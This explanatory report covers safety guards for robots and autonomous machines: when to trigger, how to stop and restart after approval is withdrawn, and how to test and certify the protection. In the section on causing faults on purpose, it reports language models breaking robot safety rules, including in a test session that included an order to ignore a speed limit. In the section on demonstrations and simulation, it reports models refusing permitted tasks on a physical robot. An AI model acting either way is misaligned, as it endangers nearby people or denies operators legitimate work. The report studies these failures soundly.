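A simplified calculation shows why there is no time to ask the pilot. Suppose a jet dives at 200 m/s and an angle of 30°, so it loses 100 m of height per second. If it takes one second to roll upright, it loses 100 m during the roll and another 137 m pulling up with a net acceleration of 4 g. The system can therefore wait until the jet is about 240 m above flat ground, plus the margin. If the pilot then took another second to notice and react, the jet would lose 100 m more and would probably crash. To warn the pilot and wait two seconds for a response, the system would have to act at 440 m, and many deliberate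 dives would set it off.

The Air Force began installing the system in September 2014, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it saved two pilots within four months. *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, now credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in 12 incidents. Popular Science describes two pilots who passed out over Nevada about six months apart and so could not have responded to a warning. In one case, the system took over at about 2,600 feet, because recovering from a fast or steep dive takes far more height than the dive described above.

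Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. These figures come from the organisations that built the system, and a count of saves doesn't include the times it activated unnecessarily. But the saves show that a trigger can come very late and still work, provided the machine's escape is predictable and the map is accurate.

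A robot arm's escape is even more predictable than an aircraft's, which is also a reason to trigger late. But its obstacles are less predictable than terrain, because someone may well move a fixture during a shift. Setting the example arm's threshold at the full 8 cm would therefore be unwise.

### What interventions cost a robot that is learning

Frequent interventions annoy people, and Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list other problems: abrupt braking, strain on the hardware and the time a robot needs to restart after a full stop. They trained a simulated six-jointed arm to reach targets near a person, with a guard like the one in Thumm and Althoff's earlier work. The guard intervened in up to 7.5% of the policy's steps early in training and in 2.5% at the end. An episode could last 400 steps, so even a trained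 arm might be interrupted ten times in one episode.

Penalising the policy for every intervention is the obvious solution, but the right penalty was hard to find. In a simpler test with a simulated mobile robot, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect, while a penalty of 0.1 made the robot avoid interventions above all else, and its performance fell sharply.

Thumm and colleagues had more success by checking each action before the robot began it. The guard normally checks only the next short step and the stop that would follow it. The new method checks the policy's whole action and the stop after it against everywhere the person could go. If the action might trigger an intervention, the software replaces it with a random one that passes the check, or moves the target to a nearby point that the arm can reach safely. Interventions fell to about 0.25% of steps. Random replacement did not reduce the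 arm's performance on the reaching task, and moving the target reduced it only slightly.

The guard kept its full authority and the same threshold throughout. If a robot arm stops too often, changing what the policy proposes may therefore work better than widening the threshold. This works for interventions the software can foresee, such as a stop triggered by a planned path too close to a person, but not for those caused by sensor noise.

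### One threshold or several

Auto GCAS has one threshold and one response, while ETCS has up to five limits. A single threshold is easier to verify and is enough when waiting is harmless. STAR, the suturing robot, needed only its 3 mm limit because it could pause between stitches while the operator approved a new plan.

Several thresholds make sense when some responses disrupt the work more than others. A needless slowdown delays the example arm by a fraction of a second, but after a needless stop somebody may have to walk over and restart it. The threshold for slowing can therefore be much tighter than the one for stopping. ActFovea's choice between damping a robot's motion and holding it still follows similar reasoning.

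Slowing the arm also lets it drift farther before it has to stop. Suppose the arm is drifting at 0.5 m/s and the guard begins to slow it at 3 cm. By the time the sideways speed has fallen to 0.2 m/s, the tip is 7.6 cm from its line. At this lower speed, D_max is 11.6 cm instead of 8 cm, so the tip can drift for another 0.2 s before the arm has to stop. The learned policy can compute four new chunks in that time, and one of them may bring the arm back to its line.

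Engineers may come to depend on the milder response. If they fixed the stop at 11.6 cm and the slowing failed, the tip would still be drifting at 0.5 m/s when it reached that limit, and it would hit the fixture. ETCS avoids this mistake by calculating the emergency limit from the train's measured speed, whether or not the driver has braked. The arm's guard should do the same, keeping the limit at 8 cm if the tip is still drifting at 0.5 m/s.

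Noise limits how early the guard can slow the arm. With a standard deviation of 1 cm, about 0.3% of readings lie more than 3 cm from the line, which is nearly 10,000 an hour at 1 kHz. The guard would have to wait for several such readings in a row, or average readings, before slowing the arm. If the fixture stood 10 cm away instead of 15 cm, D_max at 0.5 m/s would be only 3 cm. The thresholds for slowing and stopping would then coincide, so the same noisy readings could also stop the arm.

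## When a plan must be invalidated and what follows

An arm may have to abandon its plan even when it stays within every threshold, because the plan's approval depends on more than the arm's distance from the planned path. Invalidation often happens mid-movement, perhaps while the arm is holding something heavy, when stopping in place may not be safe.

### Four grounds for dropping a plan

| Ground | Example | What can detect it |
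|---|---|---|
| The machine has left its envelope | The tip is 6 cm from its line | A monitor that measures position |
| An assumption has proved false | A box is standing on the bench | A sensor that checks the bench |
| The approval has expired | Ten seconds have passed | A clock |
| A person has withdrawn the approval | The technician learns that the part belongs to another order | Only the person |

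Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, built several of these grounds into a simulated 30-tonne excavator that takes its tasks from a language model. Each approval is a single-use "lease" with an expiry time, and it covers one exact motion under the operator's current instructions. While the excavator moves, a guard checks every 10 ms whether the approval still holds and whether any joint has strayed more than about 6° from the plan. If either check fails, the guard ends the approval and begins stopping the excavator.

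The guard needs some tolerance because the excavator never stands perfectly still. In all 52 loaded tests with a delay between approval and start, the joints had drifted by up to 0.2° by the time the motion began. A guard that required an exact match would have blocked every one of these tests.

Withdrawal differs from the other grounds because it can apply to a motion that is physically safe. In the excavator tests, the operator closed a dumping site after approving a dump there. The motion was smooth, hit nothing and stayed within the joint limits, so a guard that measured only distances and forces would have let it continue. When the operator closed the site half a second after the approval, before the motion had begun, three simpler checking programs missed the withdrawal and let the excavator drop its full load there. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) makes the same distinction for industrial robots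 in general in *Physical AI Safety*, an Automation World article, writing that a safe action can be unauthorised and that withdrawn authority is neither a fault nor a hazard.

If no collision is imminent, the machine has time to select a gentle stop. But it usually has no data on why a technician withdrew approval. She may have noticed a wrong order number or seen a danger that the sensors missed. It therefore makes sense to give her two controls, one to cancel the task and one for emergencies.

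Some false assumptions also require a faster response than others. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, a proposal for supervising robots after certification, separate sudden changes from gradual ones. If a door opens into an area that nobody has cleared, the robot must respond at once. If a warehouse slowly fills with different goods and different people, the robot may be working exactly as it did when it was certified, but its certificate no longer describes the warehouse. Eide and Holt would then have people certify the robot again or revise the conditions it may work in, rather than restrict the robot as if it were faulty.

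### The last safe moment

Suppose a box slides onto the bench 0.5 m ahead of the example arm, which is moving at 1 m/s. The assumption that the bench is clear is now false, but the arm doesn't have to brake yet. Braking takes 0.1 m, which leaves 0.4 m, or 0.4 s at full speed. The guard needs 50 ms to act, so it must decide to stop within 0.35 s. For a stationary obstacle at distance d, the time left for the decision is

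T = (d − v²/2a)/v − t

where v is the speed, a the deceleration and t the latency. With the supervisor's latency of 1 s, T is −0.6 s, so she would have had to react 0.6 s before the box appeared.

The guard could use the 0.35 s to let the arm continue at full speed while the learned policy, at 20 Hz, computes up to seven new action chunks, one of which may lead around the box. The arm may follow that path only if the path stays inside the approved envelope. Or the guard could drop the plan immediately and brake more gently over the spare distance. At a quarter of its full deceleration, the arm would still come to rest 5 cm short of the box. The gentler stop is probably better for an arm carrying an open cup, and it doesn't depend on the policy finding a path around the box.

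A moving obstacle leaves the guard less time to decide. If a hand appears 0.5 m away and approaches at 0.5 m/s, the guard has only 0.15 s. At 2 m/s, T is −0.05 s, so even an immediate decision would not stop the arm in time. The guard must therefore slow the arm before anyone could appear that close.

The arm can also run out of safe places to stop without crossing any limit. Suppose its planned line passes over a furnace, where it would overheat if it stopped, so its failsafe trajectories end either before the furnace or beyond it. If somebody puts a crate on the far side, the arm must stop before the furnace. At that point it is still on its line, on time and below its speed limit, so a guard that triggers only when the arm leaves its envelope would act too late for a safe stop.

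The robot should therefore drop the plan as soon as the next step would leave its arm without a verified way to a safe state. Thumm and Althoff's guard applies this rule every 4 ms. After that point, finishing the movement may be the least dangerous choice. Pilots follow a similar rule at take-off. Above a speed called V1, there may not be enough runway left to stop, so they take off even if an engine fails.

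The stopping motion also has to be ready in time. Heydari Shahna and colleagues' software calculated it only after the withdrawal. The calculation took a median of 142 ms, and they paused the simulated excavator during it, but a real machine would keep moving. The example arm would travel 14 cm in that time and use two fifths of its 0.35 s, which is a good reason to have a checked stopping motion ready beforehand.

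### When stopping is dangerous

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways to stop:

| Category | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine loses power immediately | It may coast, fall or drop its load |
| 1 | The machine brakes under control, then loses power | It may fall or drop its load once the power is off |
| 2 | The machine brakes under control and keeps its power | A later fault could make it move again |

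Eide and Holt stress that the choice among these should be based on a risk assessment, not habit. Their example is a robot that loses its authorisation while lifting a patient from a bed into a wheelchair. Stopping halfway could cause the injury that the withdrawal was meant to prevent.

An arm holding a load has a milder version of this problem. If the example arm is carrying a 10 kg casting with a suction gripper, a Category 0 stop may switch off the suction, and the casting could fall on somebody's foot. With a Category 2 stop, the arm keeps hold of it. But if the arm has pinned a technician against the bench, holding its position keeps the pressure on her, so the arm has to back away.

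The excavator tests compared two ways of stopping. One froze the target position of every joint at once. The other followed a smooth stopping curve that the software had checked against the machine's limits, and tipped the bucket back to keep the soil in. The first row of the table covers withdrawals while the bucket was emptying, and the other rows cover withdrawals while the excavator was swinging a full bucket.

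| Worst result | No guard | Freeze | Checked stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil dropped in the closed site | 1.23 m³ | 0.24 m³ | 0.33 m³ |
| Time to settle | – | 6.3 s | 2.1 s |
| Swing back after stopping | – | 24.9° | 0.05° |
| Peak swing torque, as a share of the nominal limit | – | 102% | 74% |

Freezing spilled slightly less soil, but with a full bucket it overloaded the swing drive and made the excavator swing back almost 25°, which could hit someone standing beside it. The checked stop also needed room, because its planned path continued the swing by up to 33°. The best response therefore depended on what the excavator was doing when the operator withdrew approval. If the operator withdrew it before dumping began, both methods kept all the soil out of the closed site.

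Once a needle is in tissue, finishing the pass may be safer than stopping. If STAR stopped with its needle halfway through the intestine, the tissue could tear against the needle when the next breath moved it. A needle that enters during the first 0.64 s of the 1.14 s pause between breaths can finish its 0.5 s pass before the next breath. Finishing is sensible if the operator has only changed her mind about the next stitch, but not if the needle is heading for a blood vessel.

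The SAE J3016 standard for self-driving cars uses "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state a car should reach when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. Some risk remains, because a car stopped in a live motorway lane is an obstacle. A driver coming up behind at 130 km/h, who takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², needs about 147 m to stop, which may be further than she can see around a bend. The hard shoulder is safer, but reaching it requires changing lanes, possibly with the same sensors that have just failed.

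Pulling over can also be the wrong choice. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision and tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 6 m. The car should have stayed where it was, although moving out of traffic is usually right on a motorway.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

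A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its balance, so it needs power to stand. A Category 0 stop cuts that power, so the robot collapses and can hit anyone within about its own height. The American company Agility Robotics met this problem with its humanoid, Digit. In *Built for the Real World*, the company recalls that its third-generation robot at first had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard, because a communication failure could make Digit fall.

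Agility's engineers later moved the safety controller onto the robot and added a Category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, this stop keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling over. Agility still kept its working robots behind physical barriers.

Digit 5, which the company unveiled in September 2026, is supposed to work without them. It looks for people and can move out of their way, stand still or sit down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when somebody comes round a corner. This makes mechanical sense, although it looks like cowering, because a robot that is already low has less far to fall. If its posture is stable without power, the controller can also safely switch the motors off.

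Lowering itself takes time, though, and the robot must balance throughout. How quickly Digit 5 can do this in mid-stride, or with the 50 pounds (23 kg) it can carry, matters more than a video showing that it can. The robot responds only after its AI detects a person, so the response does not protect anyone the AI misses. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) notes that legged humanoids are still less predictable and riskier near people than similar machines on wheels. A person can also stop the robot with a hand-held pendant, according to Koetsier's *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (2026). Agility plans to ship Digit 5 in 2027.

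There is still no finished safety standard for such machines. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around, ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks but excludes robots that balance, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply to industrial sites. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It will cover industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power. The standard was a working draft in June 2025 and has since become a committee draft, so it must pass at least one more round of review before publication.

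Even when finished, the standard will cover only part of the problem. It applies to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public and, like ISO 10218, leaves out dangerous loads such as acids. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and a separate Part 2 will cover how a factory installs and uses it. A buyer in 2027 may have to judge Digit 5 against a draft. Agility has a stake in the result, since it proposed the standard, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, and is helping to write it.

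### Approving the way out

If the right way to stop depends on what the machine is doing, somebody has to decide on it in advance for each phase of the work. Gill-Lakhowal proposes that automation teams define approved exit states, so that a withdrawal at any point leads to a response that people have already accepted. For the example arm, the list might look like this:

| Phase | Approved exit | Reason |
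|---|---|---|
| Moving to the part | Brake and hold still | The gripper is empty |
| Closing the gripper | Open it and back away | A half-gripped part could slip |
| Carrying the part | Brake, keep gripping, then set the part down at the nearest marked place | Losing power could drop it |
| Lowering the part onto the bench | Finish if the place is clear, otherwise hold still | The bench will soon support the part |

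PackML, a common set of operating states for packaging machines, and ISA-88, a standard for batch production, may already define some of the exits a factory needs, as may the positions that valves take when they lose power. Gill-Lakhowal advises teams to check which situations these cover. For example, a "stopped" state may not specify what a robot should do with a glass bottle it is holding.

Once the plan is invalid, the arm is no longer allowed to follow it, yet most of these exits require movement. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots controlled by language models, suggests separately authorising a few emergency actions beforehand, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force or returning to a marked safe position. These actions remain available when everything else is forbidden, but only under narrow conditions.

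Eide and Holt have the robot abandon an invalidated plan in steps. It switches to a restricted mode, slows down and brings its task to a safe intermediate state, for example by returning the patient to a supported position. It then asks a qualified person to take over. If nobody does so within a set time, it makes a controlled stop. A collision or a breach of a force limit can trigger an immediate power cut instead.

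Eide and Holt's scheme could let a robot keep working long after a person withdraws approval, provided the work counts as part of an exit. If the patient transfer takes another minute, that person has gained little control. A time limit and a speed cap for each exit would help, but they haven't worked out how long the steps should take, and nobody has tested the scheme on a robot.

Gill-Lakhowal also proposes testing the exits by withdrawing authority at random points and checking the machine's behavior against the approved plan. Random timing matters because engineers tend to test the moments they have already thought about. Heydari Shahna and colleagues used ten fixed moments in each of four digging scenarios, from 0.8 to 17.3 s after the start and about 1.8 s apart. An unsafe phase as short as STAR's needle pass could fall between two of them.

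Finding such a phase takes many random tests. If stopping is dangerous during 1% of a task, the probability that n random withdrawals all miss that part is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about 300 withdrawals. Running that many is quick in simulation but slow on a real machine, and it makes sense for testers to add extra withdrawals around grasps, releases and footsteps.

Gill-Lakhowal also wants companies to record how quickly a withdrawal reaches the motors, who approved the exit and what authority the machine had throughout. The delay is easy to overlook, but if the cancel command takes 200 ms to cross a factory's wireless network, the example arm travels 20 cm before its guard receives it.

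A related question is whose stop requests a machine should obey. *NAQD Env* (2026), a test for language agents, says the agent should honour a request to stop even if it can't properly confirm who sent it, but should never honour a request for more authority without that confirmation. For software, a false stop usually only causes a delay. A humanoid on a staircase or a car on a motorway could hurt somebody by stopping, and Eide and Holt warn that attackers could force dangerous stops with false signals. The rule still seems right for robots if an unconfirmed request triggers the approved exit rather than an immediate loss of power.

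### What restarting requires

The old commands must be cancelled before anyone decides how to restart. A learned policy may still have a chunk of actions waiting when the arm stops, and the arm could carry them out when it regains permission to move. *NavGPT-3* (2026), a control system for navigating robots, prevents this by giving each command the version number of the permission under which it was issued. The number goes up whenever the system withdraws or replaces a permission, and commands with an old number have no effect. After a protective stop, the robot can't move until the stop has been cleared, its picture of the surroundings is up to date and it has a new permission.

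Automatic resumption is the quickest way to restart, and it saves workers from pressing a button each time a technician walks through the outer field of a laser scanner, which might happen 50 times a shift. But an empty sensor field doesn't prove that the area is empty. The technician may be kneeling behind a fixture to clear a jam, with her hand where the arm is about to go. Automatic resumption therefore suits short interruptions with a known cause, when a sensor can reliably confirm that the cause is gone. The robot should also restart at low speed.

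*NAQD Env* adds that work may resume only once the last cause of the interruption has been repaired. If a hand stops the example arm and the approval expires while the hand is there, the arm must still wait for approval after the hand leaves.

Requiring a new approval of the old plan lets a person look behind the fixture and ask why the arm stopped. Machine-safety rules already require something similar after an emergency stop. Resetting the button must not restart the machine, only allow somebody to restart it. But a supervisor who has approved 40 harmless restarts may approve the next out of habit, without looking. The old plan may also no longer fit, because it assumed that the arm would start at one end of the bench, and the arm is now in the middle with a part in its gripper.

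A new plan starts from the machine's actual position. Heydari Shahna and colleagues require both a new plan and a new approval. When the operator reopened the site, the excavator got a new motion that began from rest, and it completed the job this way in all 96 test runs with a guard. This process takes time, and a factory arm that needed even one minute after every interruption would get little done. A new plan can also repeat the old mistake if the software has no information about what went wrong.

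The ground for invalidation is a reasonable guide to which of these to use:

| Why the plan lost its approval | What should come before a restart |
|---|---|
| The machine left its envelope | A known cause and a new plan from its present position, with a new approval |
| An assumption was false for a moment | Automatic resumption, if a sensor confirms that the assumption holds again |
| An assumption is no longer true | A new plan and a new approval |
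| The approval expired | A fresh check of the assumptions and a new approval |
| A person withdrew the approval | A new approval from somebody with the authority to give it |

The last row should have no automatic exception. If the technician cancelled the task because of something only she could see, no sensor can confirm that her reason no longer applies.

When a fault is serious enough to keep a robot out of service for days, Eide and Holt propose a gradual return. At first, a person confirms every consequential action before the robot carries it out. A supervised trial follows, then an audit of what went wrong, and a robot that has lost its authorisation completely must also be certified again. They argue that companies need a credible way to return a robot to service, because an operator who expects any suspension to be permanent has a reason to hide problems. With a fast arm, however,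 a person can confirm only whole tasks, such as "move this part to the bench".

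## What evidence shows that the protection works

Before a robot starts work, or returns to it after a serious fault, an assessor has to judge whether its protection is good enough. The assessor needs tests that cover the whole chain, from the moment a hand comes into view until the arm stops moving. Separate tests of the parts aren't enough, because a guard that always gives the correct output is still no use if its stop command reaches the brakes too late.

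### Measuring the worst delay

To measure the example arm's reaction time, the assessor can push a dummy hand through a light beam into the arm's path. Breaking the beam starts a clock, and an accelerometer on the arm's tip stops the clock when the arm begins to brake. The clock should be separate from the robot's software because the software's log normally begins when an image arrives, which leaves out the time the camera took to capture and send it.

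The longest delay matters more than the average. Suppose the guard takes 40 ms in 999 out of 1,000 cycles and 300 ms in the remaining one. The average is 40.3 ms, within the 50 ms allowed. But with a hand 0.3 m away, the arm has 0.2 s before it must brake, so it could hit the hand during a slow cycle. At 20 Hz, there would be about 72 slow cycles an hour. Engineers call this variation "jitter" and say that a cycle that exceeds its time limit has "missed its deadline".

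Slow cycles tend to happen when the computer is busy or hot, so the assessor should measure over a whole shift, while the policy computes new chunks, the cameras stream, the software writes logs and other machines use the network. An average, such as the 49.3 ms of Park and colleagues' guard, gives little idea of the slowest cycle in a factory.

Measurement can't establish the guard's maximum response time. Even after a million on-time cycles, which take about 14 hours at 20 Hz, the next could still be late. The usual remedy is a watchdog, a separate timer that stops the arm unless the guard signals it within a set time, such as 60 ms. A missed deadline then causes a needless stop instead of a collision. The assessor can test the watchdog by freezing the guard's program.

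Limits on individual control loops are easier to write into a standard than a limit on the robot's total response time. China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect in April 2027. According to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a robot must update its measurements of its own body at least 200 times a second and compute whole-body motion within 20 ms, and its joint control cycle should take no more than 1 ms. A humanoid could meet all three limits and still respond late to a person's hand, because none of them covers the time it needs to detect a person or apply its brakes.

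### Causing faults on purpose

A robot that works well in normal conditions may still fail when one of its parts fails. In fault injection, the assessor deliberately causes faults and watches what the robot does.

| Fault | How to cause it | How the example arm passes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen camera | Keep sending the last image with fresh time stamps | It stops, although the image looks normal |
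| Delayed messages | Hold back the guard's commands for 100 ms, then 200 ms | It slows or stops before the delay uses up its 0.2 s |
| Wrong payload | Hand it a heavier part than the plan states | It refuses the part or allows for a longer braking distance |
| Person from a blind spot | Push a dummy out from behind a pallet | It was already slow enough to stop in time |

Testing with a frozen image that has fresh time stamps matters because a program that checks only an image's age would accept it. Halos, NVIDIA's safety platform for robots, discards camera reports with time stamps that are too old. This check works only while the clocks agree, so an assessor should also test with one clock set wrong by 200 ms.

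A heavy part can make the arm's other calculations wrong. If the extra weight cuts the arm's deceleration from 5 to 4 m/s², its braking distance grows from 10 to 12.5 cm. A guard that still allowed only 10 cm would brake too late, even with a perfect camera.

The blind-spot test checks how the arm behaves before anyone appears. If a person could step out 50 cm from the tip at walking pace, the separation formula limits the arm to 0.52 m/s. An arm that passes the pallet at 1 m/s therefore fails, however quickly its guard reacts to the dummy.

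Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) built faults into a test for language models that direct a humanoid, described in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* The models had to follow five rules. For example, the robot had to stop if its camera disconnected or a person came within 0.5 m, and could use at most 30% of its speed when a person was within 1 m. In each session of 100 commands, the script brought the person closer, briefly disconnected the camera twice, let the battery run down and included an order to ignore the speed limit.

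GPT-4o-mini broke the rules up to 13 times per session, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had few or no violations. These are small, older models, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The main results also come from tests that used text and invented sensor readings, without a moving robot.

The camera test was fairly easy because the software reported to the model that the camera had disconnected. A frozen camera would be harder to detect because it appears to be working. The scoring also allowed 500 ms for a response because the models ran on distant servers, and the example arm would travel half a metre in that time. Bajrami and colleagues want conventional monitors to enforce limits of this kind, and language models to handle matters such as not handing over a tool blade-first.

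### What to record

The assessor measures the detection rate, which is the share of staged hazards to which the robot responded. The assessor also has to count false stops per hour of ordinary work, because an arm that stopped at every shadow would have a detection rate of 100%.

Lead time is the time between the start of braking and the last moment when braking would still have prevented harm. For a hand 0.3 m away, the example guard has a lead time of 0.15 s. The shortest lead time in the tests matters most because it shows how close the arm came to braking too late. The assessor should also note what happened after each stop, such as whether the arm dropped its part, kept somebody pinned or restarted by itself.

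Bajrami and colleagues classify responses as correct, too cautious, not cautious enough, or full violations. Refusing to move when a person is 80 cm away counts as too cautious, because the rules allow slow movement there. When the researchers shortened the models' conversation history, behavioural problems fell by 42 to 57% on average for each of the three models. However, GPT-4o-mini's violations rose from 3.8 to 7.2 per session, an increase that a single combined score could have hidden.

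Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* lists five items for the log: the sensor state, the software versions, the proposed action, the guard's decision and the command sent to the motors. It gives near misses as much weight as accidents. An assessor who looks at every lead time below 50 ms will learn about a blind spot much sooner than one who waits for injuries.

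### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the arm has stopped for the dummy hand in all of n trials. If the true probability of a miss is p, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if p were larger than 3/n, a clean record would have been unlikely, and the assessor can say with 95% confidence that

p < 3/n

The table applies this bound to the example arm, assuming that a hand enters its path ten times an hour.

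| Trials without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate per entry | Misses per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.003 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 0.000001 |

The last row is roughly what machine safety standards require. ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, grades safety functions from performance level a to e. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows a probability of dangerous failure between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the protection unable to work when somebody needs it. The comparison is rough because a broken relay stays broken until someone repairs it, while a camera may miss one hand and detect the next.

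Showing level d by running the robot would take three million hours without a dangerous failure. One arm running day and night would need about 340 years, and a hundred arms would need almost three and a half years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, and the assessor might have to start again after a new version of the software.

Even level d allows some failures in a large fleet. Robotics & Automation News cites a projection that manufacturers will ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If each worked 2,000 hours a year and failed at the highest rate level d allows, about 100 would have a dangerous failure each year. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because harm also requires a person to be in the robot's way when it fails.

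To reach level d, engineers use two channels instead of one, add self-tests, and calculate how often a dangerous fault would go undetected. They base the calculation on experience of how often relays, switches and processors fail. A trained detector doesn't fit this method, because the detector can miss a person in unusual clothing while every component works as designed. According to Automation World, the safety controller in Agility's humanoid Digit provides functions that meet level d. That rating is useful, but a buyer can't tell from it how often the robot's AI would miss a worker.

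### Why demonstrations and simulation fall short

Success rates from demonstrations are far from these figures and usually measure whether the robot completed its task, not whether people were protected. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) gives a 96% success rate for a pilot in which a robot picked and packed parts for Mercedes-Benz. That rate doesn't show how safe the robot was, because a failed pick may be harmless and a successful one may have passed a few centimetres from somebody's face. The Chinese standards' requirement that a humanoid succeed in at least 90% of one-armed grasps of rigid objects has the same limitation.

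Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, adds that polished demonstrations take place under ideal conditions and reveal nothing about rare and confusing situations. The 3/n bound has the same weakness, because it holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the work. Ten thousand trials with one dummy under one lamp are closer to a single test under those conditions than to 10,000 independent trials.

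Simulation can supply 30 million trials, but the bound then applies only to the simulated robot. If the simulator leaves out glare, more trials won't show how glare affects the robot. Benchmarks such as LIBERO-Safety are useful for comparing policies, but a low collision rate there doesn't establish a low rate in a particular workshop.

*LEASH* (2026), a study of safety checks for robots directed by AI models, found that the models behaved very differently in simulation and on a physical robot. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined tasks with a person present. On the physical robot, every model except Grok 4.7 declined both test tasks without moving the arm. The researchers suspect that built-in safety rules make the models too cautious near people. Each physical result comes from a single run, so the size of the difference is uncertain. An assessor also can't assume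 that other robots will be more cautious in reality than in simulation.

Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for proving that there are none. An assessor can search millions of simulated cases for the worst ones and repeat those on the real arm. If the real arm brakes later than the simulated one, the simulator needs correcting before anyone relies on its other results.

### When the policy and the guard share a mistake

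Two channels make a robot safer only if they fail separately. Suppose the arm has two detectors, either of which can stop it, and each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours on average. Technicians check both every eight hours. The probability that both fail within the same eight hours is

(8/100,000)² = 6.4 × 10⁻⁹

which is less than one in a billion per hour. Now suppose that 2% of failures affect both detectors at once, for example through a shared power supply. These alone occur at a rate of

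0.02 × 1/100,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

That is 250 times as often, but still within level d. If half of all failures were shared, the rate would be 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, five times the limit for level d.

A learned policy and its guard can fail together if they share a camera or a trained detector. Stanford Law School describes a pallet that blocks the one camera they both use, so the guard approves a path through space that only looks empty. If they use separate cameras but share a trained detector, both may still fail to recognise a worker kneeling under a tarpaulin.

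An assessor can check the test results for failures shared by the policy and the guard. If each misses 1% of staged hands and their failures are independent, both will miss the same hand about once in 10,000 trials. Five joint misses in 1,000 trials would therefore be strong evidence of a common cause.

One remedy is to use separate sensors, preferably ones that work on different physical principles. A laser scanner, for instance, works in the dark, where a camera may not. According to Robotics & Automation News, the humanoid Gene.01 has a skin that senses touch, pressure, temperature and nearby objects. Touch sensing can't prevent a collision, but it can limit how long the robot keeps pushing. Cameras on the walls may also cover the area behind a pallet that blocks the robot's own view.

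NVIDIA uses wall cameras in a design for forklifts that load trailers. A forklift's onboard sensors may register the trailer walls as obstacles and slow it almost to a halt. The system therefore switches off the forklift's onboard safety functions while the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras detect nobody in the loading area. It switches them back on if a worker enters or if steam or poor light makes the images unreliable.

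This arrangement loses some of the benefit of separate sensors. While the onboard functions are off, a worker whom the wall cameras miss has no second layer of protection. An assessor should therefore test the cameras as if they were the only safeguard. A system that could only add restrictions would be slower but easier to justify.

Physical restrictions, such as a fence, a mechanical stop on a joint or a rule against putting pallets beside the arm, work in any light because they don't require the robot to recognize anything. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues for safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter. The brake fits that description well, but a zone that moves with a person needs a sensor to find the person, so it is only as independent of the AI as that sensor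 is.

The robot can also be cautious when something blocks its view, treating every hidden space as if somebody stood in it. This needs no new hardware, but the robot has to know that its view is blocked, and in a crowded warehouse it may move very slowly for most of the day. Physical restrictions are probably best for an arm bolted to a bench, because the space it uses hardly changes. A humanoid that walks around a factory can't take a fence with it, so it needs both separate sensors and caution.

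### What robot makers and standards bodies say

Google DeepMind reports that its models are getting better at stopping for people. Parada (2026) writes that the company's planner can stop a robot safely when somebody comes too close, which she calls a key requirement in collaborative safety standards (*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Hansen and Xu report that the planner halted a humanoid near a person and resumed by itself only once the area was clear. But the planner's streaming version is limited to one video frame per second, and a person can walk 1.6 m between two frames.

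Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which covers the previous generation, says that stopping for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier, and leaves users responsible for operating robots safely.

*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, cites the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark, which tested 2025 models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. All of them violated constraints at least 30% of the time when they had to consider a robot's limits, physics and images together. Hansen and Xu report significant gains since then. A newer benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, also tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks for help when uncertain, but *ARC* notes that passing it would not certify a robot for a particular site.

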